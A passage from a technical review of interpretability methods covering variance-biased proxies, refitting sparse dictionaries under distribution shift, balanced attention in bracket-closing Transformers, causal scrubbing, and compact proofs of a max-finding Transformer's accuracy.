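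With the top two principal components (the SVD directions of the vectors after subtracting their mean), the network identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. A plot of the top two components showed two clean clusters defined by the easy feature, so a viewer could have concluded that the network computed only that feature.

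Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. Another part arises because a nonlinear feature can be computed in more than one way, which spreads its variance over several intermediate patterns. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network had learned both. A simplified proxy could therefore easily lose a pattern that is rare in Java and common in Go.

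The bias doesn't always favour simple features. In Transformers that classified Dyck sentences, maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, while a simpler feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most just before the output. This makes it hard to predict which features a projection will drop. Lampinen and colleagues offer their result only as a possible explanation for the gaps in the code and bracket experiments, because they studied different settings.

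In language models, a projection can also retain most of the variance and still severely damage predictions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected the residual stream of GPT-2 onto its highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8. Keeping 8 of the 768 directions retained about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. As in Qwen-2.5-7B, a few directions hold most of the variance, with two accounting for 90% of it after block 3.

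A different metric would not necessarily help. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance, gave similarly biased results. Ignoring variance altogether would create the opposite problem, since most directions are noise. In the paper's two-feature network, all but two dimensions of the layer before the output are irrelevant to the network's behaviour.

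They also argue that causal tests such as ablation solve only part of the problem. Researchers usually choose what to ablate with PCA, clustering or regression, so a test can confirm that a feature matters but not reveal features these methods missed. A strong intervention can also overwhelm a second mechanism and make the first look like the only one. They recommend characterizing the model's behaviour as fully as possible and looking for behaviours that the known features don't explain. In the two-feature network, this check would work immediately, because the top two components leave the hard output at chance. In a code model, the low agreement on repeated words is a similar clue.

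### Refitting on the new inputs

Friedman and colleagues suggest that some gaps might disappear if researchers also fitted the proxy on out-of-distribution data. For instance, clustering might match the bracket model better if the sample included more deeply nested sentences. They doubt that this would recover important features with low variance.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tried a version of this remedy on sparse autoencoders and transcoders. These proxies may have the same weakness as SVD, because training them to minimize squared error favours high-variance features. For an activation vector $h$, they output

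$$\hat{h} = W z + b,$$

where $z$ contains the feature strengths and the columns of $W$ are the dictionary vectors. The adaptation changes $W$ and $b$ but leaves the calculation of $z$ alone, so the same input activates the same features as before.

The method collects activation vectors from the new inputs and finds the $r$ directions that hold most of their squared length. If $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ is the projection onto these directions and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the top $r$ directions of the dictionary, the mismatch is

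$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F .$$

Lim and colleagues call this the faithfulness gap, although it is a distance between two subspaces and doesn't compare any outputs. The adaptation has two steps. It first rotates the dictionary into the new subspace, with the rotation that changes the dictionary vectors least, which gives $\widetilde{W}$. It then refits $W$ and $b$ by minimizing

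$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - W z_i - b \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert (I-\Pi_{\text{new}})W \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - \widetilde{W} \rVert_F^2 .$$

The penalties discourage the refit from leaving the new subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary. Both steps have exact solutions, and together they took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small.

In a controlled experiment, a sparse autoencoder was trained on the hidden layer of a small MLP, and the input distribution was then gradually rotated and rescaled. The mismatch and the reconstruction error of the unadapted autoencoder grew with the shift. With adaptation, the mismatch stayed near zero and the error stayed nearly constant. This confirms that refitting can follow a change in the high-variance directions. It provides little evidence about importance, because the first step removes the mismatch by construction and reconstruction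 error itself measures variance.

The language-model experiments also measured effects on the output. The new inputs were recent web text, financial filings and prompts designed to elicit false statements. One metric is the absolute change in cross-entropy loss when the proxy replaces the original activations. The other, normalized comprehensiveness, is the fall in the target token's logit when the 32 most important features are removed, as a share of the fall when all features are removed. The table gives results for the prompts designed to elicit false statements.

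| Original model and proxy | Comprehensiveness, before and after adaptation | Change in loss, before and after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, transcoder | 0.737, 0.963 | 0.0473, 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 1.021, 1.693 | 0.0354, 0.0276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoder | 0.789, 0.794 | 0.0652, 0.0602 |

The change in loss shrank by 97% for GPT-2, 22% for Pythia and 8% for Llama. The GPT-2 figure depends heavily on how many activation vectors the refit uses. It came from a refit with 2,048 vectors, and with 4,096 the change in loss was 0.0121, almost nine times as large. Still, on GPT-2 the method beat every alternative, including a transcoder retrained from scratch on 100 million tokens of the new text, on all three kinds of new input.

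Comprehensiveness is harder to interpret because its baseline is the proxy's logit rather than the original model's. A proxy can score higher by concentrating its effect in fewer features without matching the original any better. On held-out text from GPT-2's own training corpus, where there was no distribution shift, adaptation raised the transcoder's score from 1.011 to 1.109 and left the loss almost unchanged. At least some of the improvement on new inputs may therefore be unrelated to distribution shift.

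The strongest evidence about variance comes from running the two steps separately on the GPT-2 transcoder. Rotation alone reduced the mismatch from 7.63 to 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a mismatch of 5.88 but raised comprehensiveness to 0.85, and the two steps together raised it to 0.96. A dictionary can therefore cover exactly the directions with the most variance on the new inputs while its features account for less of the output than before.

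The method needs inputs from each new source, but no labels. Lim and colleagues estimated the subspace from 2,000 prompts per new source and tuned the settings for each source on held-out data. The best settings varied widely. For sparse autoencoders on Pythia, they chose 4 directions for two sources and 1,024 for the third, and for some sources they skipped the refit.

A similar test could be run on the code models by refitting the copying head's 16 directions on JavaScript, PHP and Go. If agreement on repeated words rose from 61% towards the 75% found in Java, the gap would be largely due to the Java sample. If agreement barely changed, low variance or the weaker context in those languages would be more likely causes. Either result would help to explain the head. But refitting is of little use for predicting behaviour on inputs that nobody has collected yet, because it requires those inputs,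 and anyone who has them can run the original model on them directly.

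## Bracket models with the same behaviour and different internals

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer Transformer can close brackets correctly without an attention pattern that singles out the bracket on top of the stack. Such a pattern would look like direct evidence for the stack algorithm, but they found that trained networks usually lack it. They call methods "myopic" if they examine one component at a time, such as one head's attention or one weight matrix.

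*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, instead introduced a method for testing an explanation of a whole network at once, and applied it to a small network that classifies strings of parentheses. The tests exposed errors in a plausible explanation, but some wrong explanations can pass them.

### Closed pairs that cancel out

Once a pair of brackets has closed, it has no effect on what can come next, so the stack algorithm ignores it. A Transformer can instead attend to both brackets of a closed pair and let their contributions cancel.

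Wen and colleagues study networks with a "minimal" first layer, which gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and on the nesting depth just after it. Let $o$ be the vector of an opening bracket and $c$ the vector of the closing bracket that matches it. Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors of any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. With $W_K$ and $W_Q$ for the key and query matrices of the second layer, the balance condition is

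$$(o - c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(x - y) = 0.$$

The attention score of an opening bracket minus the score of its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that could be the query. The softmax turns this constant difference in scores into a constant ratio of attention weights. If the opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, the network can cancel the pair by giving the partner a value vector that is twice as long and points the opposite way. If the ratio changed with the query, fixed value vectors couldn't cancel the pair every time.

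The condition doesn't restrict how much attention one pair gets relative to another, so the head can favour recent brackets, early brackets or one type of bracket. It can even attend uniformly, because setting the key and query matrices to zero makes all the scores equal.

A network with uniform attention can give its value vectors a separate direction for each combination of bracket type and depth, positive for an opening bracket and negative for the matching closing bracket. After "( [ { }", the curly brackets cancel, so the sum contains only a round bracket at depth 1 and a square bracket at depth 2. Uniform attention divides this sum by the sequence length, but layer normalization rescales it to a fixed size. The MLP also receives the current depth, which is 2, so it can look up the square bracket and predict "]". The output of the second layer's attention therefore contains the whole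 stack of unclosed brackets, although a plot of the attention would show only equal weights.

The theorem also proves the converse: a network of this kind that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy the balance condition. The proof inserts $\beta$ copies of a closed pair into a sequence. If $u$ is the net contribution of one copy and $v$ the contribution of everything else, the normalized attention output is

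$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\lVert v + \beta u \rVert}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, this approaches $u / \lVert u \rVert$ unless $u$ is zero. The information about which bracket is still open is in $v$, so the network loses it.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It covers two-layer networks that have a minimal first layer, are trained on squared error, and use layer normalization that rescales even tiny vectors to full length. The converse also assumes that no bracket's value vector vanishes when layer normalization subtracts the mean. Wen and colleagues show that balance is sufficient by using linearly independent bracket vectors and a six-layer MLP, and by normalizing the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. In the usual GPT design, which normalizes after the addition, balance isn't enough for unlimited lengths, because when closed pairs cancel, the averaged attention output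 shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

The minimal first layer also makes an exact stack pattern impossible. In "( ) ( [ ]", the two round opening brackets have the same type and depth, so they have identical keys and get equal attention from the last position, although only the second is still open. A network with position information could give nearly all its attention to the bracket on top of the stack. As Wen and colleagues note, less restricted networks can only have more solutions, but the proof that balance is necessary does not apply to them.

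A second theorem covers networks with nearly optimal loss on sequences of a fixed length $N$. It bounds the net contribution of a closed pair, relative to that of a short prefix, by a constant divided by $N$. But no trained network comes close to meeting the theorem's loss condition. For two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and equal chances of opening and closing, the shortest length covered is 33, and the squared error must be below about $2 \times 10^{-40}$. The theorem helps explain why balance matters for long sequences, but it doesn't prove that trained networks are balanced.

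Wen and colleagues also show that, with high probability, setting some weights to zero in a wider, random Transformer with $4L$ layers turns it into a close approximation of a target Transformer with $L$ layers. Half of the random network's layers approximate the target's computation, and the other half, which can be at any depth, pass their input on almost unchanged. For any chosen weight matrix, one can therefore prune the random network to approximate either of two different targets and leave that matrix identical in both cases. Someone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell which function the network computes.

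The proof shows that a single matrix can be uninformative, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case. Its networks come from pruning rather than training, and the matrix they share can belong to an idle layer.

### What training finds

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 4. Every network closed at least 97% of brackets correctly on new sequences from the same distribution, where guessing between the two types would give 50%. Most of the attention patterns in the second layer did not look like a stack. The patterns also changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the position embedding.

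Wen and colleagues measured the variation by comparing pairs of networks with different starting weights. For each pair, they added up the squared differences between the two networks' attention weights on the same 16 brackets. This sum averaged 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the random patterns spread attention widely. Two sharply focused heads differ by 2 at each position where they attend to different brackets, so disagreeing at only one position out of 16 would give a score of about 2. In an appendix experiment with 19-bracket sentences and a slightly different architecture, the second layers of two-layer networks differed by 7.0 to 9.3, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. Even sharply focused heads would have to disagree at about four positions to differ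 that much.

The first layers varied less in the same experiment, differing by at most 0.23. In three-layer networks, first-layer attention was close to uniform, as in the handwritten algorithm, which uses uniform attention to compute depth. Networks with a minimal first layer, the only kind the theorem covers, differed by only 0.24 in their second layer on the 16-bracket test. The theorem allows many patterns, but the trained networks had similar ones once the bracket vectors were fixed.

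The number of bracket types may also matter. The uniform-attention solution needs a direction for each combination of type and depth. These networks needed 8 directions and had 50 numbers per vector. The bracket model of Friedman and colleagues would have needed 200 directions but had 32 numbers per vector, so it may have had to rely more on focused attention. That would explain why one-hot attention fitted it so well in the training range.

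An attention pattern that looks meaningful can also be irrelevant to the task. When Wen and colleagues trained Transformers to copy bracket sequences, some heads attended only to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The residual stream can carry each bracket to the output without any attention.

Balance predicted performance on long sequences better than attention patterns did. Wen and colleagues tested networks with a minimal first layer on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Networks in which closed pairs cancelled less well were less accurate. Even a small imbalance can reduce accuracy at this length. Suppose each closed pair leaves a residue 1% as large as the contribution of the unmatched brackets, and the residues add up because they all have the same direction. A training sequence has at most 13 closed pairs, so the total residue is at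 most 13%. With 220 closed pairs, it is more than twice as large as the contribution the network needs from the unmatched brackets.

They then added a penalty to the training loss. For a sequence $s$ and a block $p$ of up to four nested, closed pairs, the penalty is

$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}_p\,\lVert T(s \mid p\,s) - T(s) \rVert^2,$$

where $T(s)$ stands for the logits on $s$ and $T(s \mid p\,s)$ for the logits on $s$ when $p$ comes before it. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long sequences. In a repeat with incomplete sequences, imbalance no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still helped. The penalty directly rewards ignoring closed pairs, so the improvement doesn't prove that balanced attention was the cause.

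Wen and colleagues say that their results do not contradict attempts to explain a whole network. The balance condition is a step towards such an explanation. It combines keys, queries and values, and applies equally to networks whose attention patterns look unrelated.

Findings from large language models are another reason to study components together. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters balance parentheses. Many attention heads and MLP neurons independently promoted an answer. Some were reliable, others promoted wrong tokens, and the models made errors when the unreliable components dominated. A correct account of one reliable head would therefore not predict when the model fails.

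### Testing a whole explanation by resampling

Redwood's classifier has three layers with two heads each. It reads up to 40 round parentheses, can attend in both directions, and decides whether the string is balanced. It is right on 99.99% of random strings. With one bracket type, two tests are enough:

- **Count test:** the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nesting test:** no prefix closes more parentheses than it has opened.

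The string "( ) ) (" passes the count test but fails the nesting test at its third symbol. The researchers hypothesize that the network works from right to left and checks that no suffix has more opening than closing parentheses. For strings with equal counts, this is equivalent to checking that no prefix has more closing than opening parentheses.

According to the hypothesis, a first-layer head averages over the symbols to the right of each position, which gives the proportion of opening parentheses in each suffix. The first two MLPs use these proportions to compute the results of the count and nesting tests. Two later heads, here called the count heads, pass on the count result, and a third, the nesting head, passes on the nesting result.

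Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a network works by replacing each component's output with its output on another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. For the balanced string "( )", the replacements could be as follows.

| Component | What the replacement must share with "( )" | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
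| First count head | passes the count test | |
| Second count head | passes the count test | ) ( |
| Nesting head | no suffix has too many opening parentheses | ) ) |
| All other inputs to the final step | nothing | ( ( |

The final step of the network combines outputs from four different strings, and if the hypothesis is right, the answer will still be "balanced". A more detailed hypothesis also specifies where each head gets its information, so the method resamples the head's inputs in the same way. The most detailed version mixes up to 51 strings in one run. Redwood Research prefers resampling to overwriting values with zeros or averages because every component keeps its normal kind of output.

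The replacement ") (" exposes an error in this hypothesis, because the second count head signals "unbalanced" for any string that starts with a closing parenthesis, even if the counts are equal. The refined count test also requires the string to start with an opening parenthesis, which rules out ") (" as a replacement but still allows "( ) ) (".

They measured loss recovered, with shuffled outputs as the 0% baseline in place of zeros.

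| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two count heads and a nesting head | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Refined count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Refined count test, with the source of the count heads' information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Refined count test, with the nesting test broken down by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with corrected proportions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
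| All details combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The breakdown by position did badly because the nesting head outputs a failure signal if any position carries one. The method draws a separate replacement for each of up to 40 positions. If each had a 2% chance of carrying a stray failure signal, 55% of the longest strings would contain at least one. Part of the error came from the first-layer head, which also attends somewhat to symbols on the left. Correcting the proportions for this extra attention raised the score from 77% to 84%.

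The percentages make the hypotheses look better than they are. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57 and recover 87% on the table's scale. The first hypothesis barely beats this, and the most detailed one is far below it.

The detailed hypothesis looks better when measured by accuracy, which is 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is so high partly because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. One of the researchers expects that recalibrating the scrubbed network's confidence would make it much better than the constant model. The explanation therefore captures real information about the network, but the loss figures alone don't show how much.

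### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

The first hypothesis recovered 88% even though it had the count test wrong. Most strings that pass the simple count test also pass the refined one, so the replacements rarely exposed the difference. The researchers write that it would not have been clear that the first hypothesis needed improving without the refined version. A similar problem affects the claim about where the count heads get their information. When the researchers replaced the relevant output of the first-layer head with its output on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

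Resampling can also remove evidence against a hypothesis. When the researchers split the nesting head's input into several terms and resampled them separately, loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific. The score rose because separate draws diluted the stray failure signals. The researchers rejected this improvement because the hypothesis also allows the terms to come from the same string, and sampling them that way gives 77% again.

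*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small computations with a known structure. One of them added four digits in a fixed order. Of the 24 possible hypotheses about that order, the correct one had zero loss, and the loss generally rose as a hypothesis got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

Other tests produced false positives because increases and decreases in loss cancelled out. Suppose scrubbing lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.2 on half of the inputs and raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 on the other half. The average stays at 0.4, so the hypothesis scores perfectly even though the behaviour has changed on every input. This mainly happens when the original model has a substantial loss. It can't have raised the parenthesis hypotheses' scores much, because the classifier's loss was already 0.0003 and could barely fall on any large group of inputs.

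A hypothesis can also pass because it is too vague. If a network computes whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ for positive numbers, the hypothesis that it computes $x_0 > x_1$ scores perfectly, since the two always agree. In a reply to *Practical Pitfalls*, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing pointed out that the method can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the hypothesis specifies their intermediate steps, but not if it treats sorting as a single step.

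Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can accept false hypotheses. It proposes letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis, or choose among the replacements it allows, to make the hypothesis look as bad as possible. This would catch the separate resampling of terms. The researchers had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible parts.

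Another option is to compare the original and scrubbed outputs on each input, for example with the KL divergence, which would catch many cancellations. One of the method's developers objected that this also penalizes an explanation for missing random noise that doesn't affect average performance.

The method has also cast doubt on the simple, well-known account of induction heads, which recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer language model. Allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens and adding further paths raised this to 86%.

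A few months later, in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, a co-author wrote that they no longer knew what such percentages meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but lower scores could mean anything from "good enough" to "basically useless". The co-author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. The parenthesis classifier would be a good test case, because it struggles on deliberately difficult strings, which the researchers left out of the scrubbing experiments.

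## A maximum-finding Transformer and proofs of its accuracy

Causal scrubbing judges an explanation by average performance, so errors that cancel out can hide a mistake. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test, turning an explanation of a small Transformer into a proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is good, the proof should take much less computation than testing every input, and the bound should be close to the true accuracy. For networks that are right 99.9% of the time, one fairly short proof guaranteed 95% accuracy, but the proofs that used the explanation in most detail guaranteed 70% or less.

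### How the network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, uses 32-dimensional vectors, has no MLP or layer normalization, and gives its answer at the last position. Training used 384,000 random inputs out of $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible ones, and average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

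Such a network is simple enough to split into separate paths. Multiplying its weight matrices together gives three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns. If we ignore position, the logits for the input $t_1, \dots, t_4$ are

$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{4} A_j\, C_{t_j} + D_{t_4}.$$

The table $S$ contains the attention scores, and the attention weights $A_j$ are the softmax of $S_{t_4,t_j}/\sqrt{32}$. Row $t$ of $C$ is what the head adds to the 64 logits when it attends to the number $t$. The table $D$ is the direct path, which carries the last number to the output through the residual stream, bypassing the head.

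In this explanation, the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The attention scores barely depend on the last number. They rise by about 1.236 for each unit of the number attended to, so attention grows by a factor of $e^{1.236}$, or about 3.4, per unit. In $C$, the entry for copying a number to its own logit is on average about 22 higher than the other entries in its row. The direct path and position have small effects. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

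If the other three numbers are all $g$ lower than the largest, the attention on the largest is

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1.236\,g}}.$$

This is about 53% for $g = 1$ and 99% for $g = 5$. With a gap of 1, the head puts the other 47% on the wrong number, so the right answer leads by only about $0.07 \times 22 \approx 1.5$ logits. Entries in the direct path have an average size of 2.5, so small components could in principle reverse a close decision, but they have almost no chance of doing so when the gap is 5.

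Copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6. This rarely matters, because the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. Only about 55 of the 384,000 training sequences would have had a maximum that small, so the network had few examples to learn from.

### From an explanation to a proof

Each proof consists of a program that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, not counting the time they spent studying the network. They leave the effects of rounding in computer arithmetic to future work.

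The longest proof is brute force, which runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation.

A much shorter "cubic" proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 20, 7, 50, 31, it checks simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 20, 50, 31 and 7, 7, 50, 31. The head's output is a weighted average, so mixing 20 and 7 can't favour a wrong answer more than the worse of these two sequences does. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the input is.

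Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the cubic proof needs only one insight from the explanation, that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token, and can treat everything else as an error term.

Still shorter proofs can't look at every combination of three numbers, so they need more of the explanation. They use three kinds of simplification:

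- **Grouping small numbers.** Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the proof treats them all as if they were the most harmful one. It requires a minimum gap, typically between 1 and 5, and counts sequences with a smaller gap as errors. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, this gives up about 6.9% of sequences.
- **Separating the paths.** The proof finds the worst case for the direct path and for the head separately, even if no single input produces both.
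- **Replacing a table by its rank-one part.** SVD splits $S$ into one dominant pattern and a remainder. The largest singular value is about 7,800 and the second is about 13, so the dominant pattern accounts for almost everything. The proof computes this pattern exactly and allows the remainder to take its most harmful values within a proved limit.

Only differences between scores in the same row affect attention. If the remainder can change such a difference by at most $r$, the guaranteed attention on the largest number is roughly

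$$A_{\max} \ge \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-(1.236\,g\; -\; r/\sqrt{32})}}.$$

Gross and colleagues call this worst-case treatment a pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation measures only the effect on average performance, which removing the remainder of $S$ doesn't hurt. Gross told Filan that keeping only the rank-one part probably even improves accuracy. A proof can't rely on average performance, because the remainder might still matter on some inputs, as the directions that SVD discarded did in the bracket model.

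### Shorter proofs guarantee less

The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried. They rounded the numbers of operations and unexplained dimensions to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
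| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |
| Low-rank attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with errors bounded by SVD only | $2^{22}$ | 0.284 | $2^{12}$ |
| Low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, with errors bounded by SVD only | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, it guaranteed 88% accuracy in under two minutes. Brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3.

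The averaging trick doubles the sub-cubic guarantee by keeping the proof from adding worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one path adds $k$ to a wrong logit and another subtracts $k$, where $k$ depends on the largest number and ranges from $-10$ to 10. The two always cancel, but each path's worst case is 10, so a proof that adds the worst cases allows for an error of 20. The trick moves the average contribution of one path into the other before taking the worst cases, which preserves most of the cancellation.

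A second trick tightens the bound on the remainder of a low-rank approximation. Without it, the guaranteed accuracy for the low-rank direct path falls to 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are presumably sequences that repeat one number four times, since there are 64 such sequences and the head's output for them is the same however it divides its attention.

At this vocabulary size, the low-rank proofs are no shorter than the basic sub-cubic one. They would save computation on larger networks, but every sub-cubic proof still has to multiply out the copying table $C$. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound $C$ with little computation, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how a product of low-rank matrices implements copying.

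Unexplained dimensionality measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about structure are correct. The brute-force proof uses no assumptions about structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $64^5 = 2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof needs the three tables with 4,096 entries each and two smaller tables for position with 256 each, for a total of 12,800 numbers, or $2^{14}$ to the nearest power of two.

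Across the strategies, shorter proofs leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding. But most of the reduction comes from splitting the network into paths, which is possible for any one-layer attention-only Transformer, whatever it has learned. The sub-cubic proofs use much more of what the researchers found in these particular networks, yet reduce the number only from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{13}$ or $2^{12}$. The measure is also calculated without checking the assumptions, so a proof based on a wrong explanation could leave just as few dimensions unexplained, and the error would instead affect the accuracy bound.

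Gross and colleagues therefore also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when the proof strategy stays the same. The rank-one explanation of attention is more accurate in some networks than in others, and the ratio of the first two singular values of $S$ measures this. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line was

$$\frac{\text{guaranteed accuracy}}{\text{true accuracy}} = 0.44 + 0.0002\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}, \qquad R^2 = 0.41.$$

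The ratio averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130, so a network one standard deviation above the mean has a bound only about 2.6 percentage points higher. The relationship has the expected direction but accounts for less than half of the variation between networks. For longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, $R^2$ ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

The pattern is the opposite across different strategies, where proofs that use more of the explanation generally have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. With a more detailed explanation, a proof can skip more of the computation, but each shortcut loses some accuracy.

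### How small errors compound

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove that small errors stay small. The table $S$ is a product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns from each one, the leftover entries looked like random noise. Multiplying the leftovers together shows that they change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85 in the network examined most closely. One unit of token size changes the score by about 7, so the leftovers matter as much as at most about a quarter of a unit of token size.

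Multiplying out the matrices takes too much computation for the shortest proofs, so they use a limit that is quicker to compute. The last column below shows the guaranteed attention that the formula gives for each limit when the other three numbers are each 5 less than the largest.

| Method | Limit on the error, $r$ | Guaranteed attention on the largest number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 99% |
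| Multiply out some of them and bound the differences within rows | 5.67 | 98% |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 96% |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 7% |
| Bound the differences within rows without multiplying out any matrices | 97 | almost 0% |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | almost 0% |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes very little computation, but here it gives a limit almost 1,500 times the true value.

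The limits grow so quickly because they allow for the worst case, in which all the errors add up instead of mostly cancelling as random errors do. A sum of 32 terms of size 1 with random signs is typically about 6, but it could be 32. A product of four matrices with an inner dimension of 32 contains three such sums, one inside another, so the worst case can be around 180 times the typical one. More layers would widen this gap further.

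A limit of 97 corresponds to about 14 units of token size. A proof would then need a gap of at least 15 to guarantee that the largest number outweighs the other three together. Only about 36% of sequences have a gap that large, which roughly agrees with the 29% accuracy that Gross and colleagues could guarantee for this network with the 97 limit.

The leftovers have some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers' entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest difference averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real figure of 1.85. The real errors are concentrated among large numbers. The researchers suggest that training tolerates more noise there because a large maximum tends to be further above the second-largest number.

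### What a loose bound says about an explanation

The networks' true accuracy is 99.9%, so the shortfall of 30 percentage points in the sub-cubic proof comes from the proof, not the networks. Gross and colleagues interpret such shortfalls as gaps in understanding. In Gross's experience, when researchers struggled to shorten a proof, it was usually because there was something they did not understand. Gross gave Filan an example from *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), which extends the method to networks with an MLP. The MLP approximates an integral by a sum, and the bounds are loose because the researchers can't explain why the approximation is so good.

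But a bound also depends on how skilfully someone writes the proof. The averaging trick doubles the sub-cubic guarantee from 35% to 70% without changing the account of how the network finds the maximum. About 7 of the missing 30 percentage points come from sequences that the proof does not cover because the gap is too small, and Gross and colleagues sketch a way to recover some of these.

Some looseness may be unavoidable even with a complete explanation. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't compound. If so, we can only show that the errors are harmless by calculating their effect. That calculation is easy for this network but doesn't help us understand how it finds the maximum.

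A loose bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. Comparing two explanations of the same network is more informative, especially if their proofs have similar lengths and use the same bounding techniques. A tight bound isn't enough by itself either, because brute force gives a perfect bound without explaining anything. So *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

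Including proof length closes a loophole in other tests. As Gross pointed out to Filan, causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the "explanation" that consists of the whole network. A one-line program that returns the maximum isn't enough for a proof either, because the proof must also connect the program to the network's weights.

The bound covers every possible input, unlike a same-prediction rate measured on a sample, so unfamiliar sequences can't invalidate it. Researchers can also give some inputs more weight and recompute the bound with the same method, but the result might be much worse. For example, if most inputs had their two largest numbers close together, the sub-cubic proof would count many of them as errors.

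### Later uses of compact proofs

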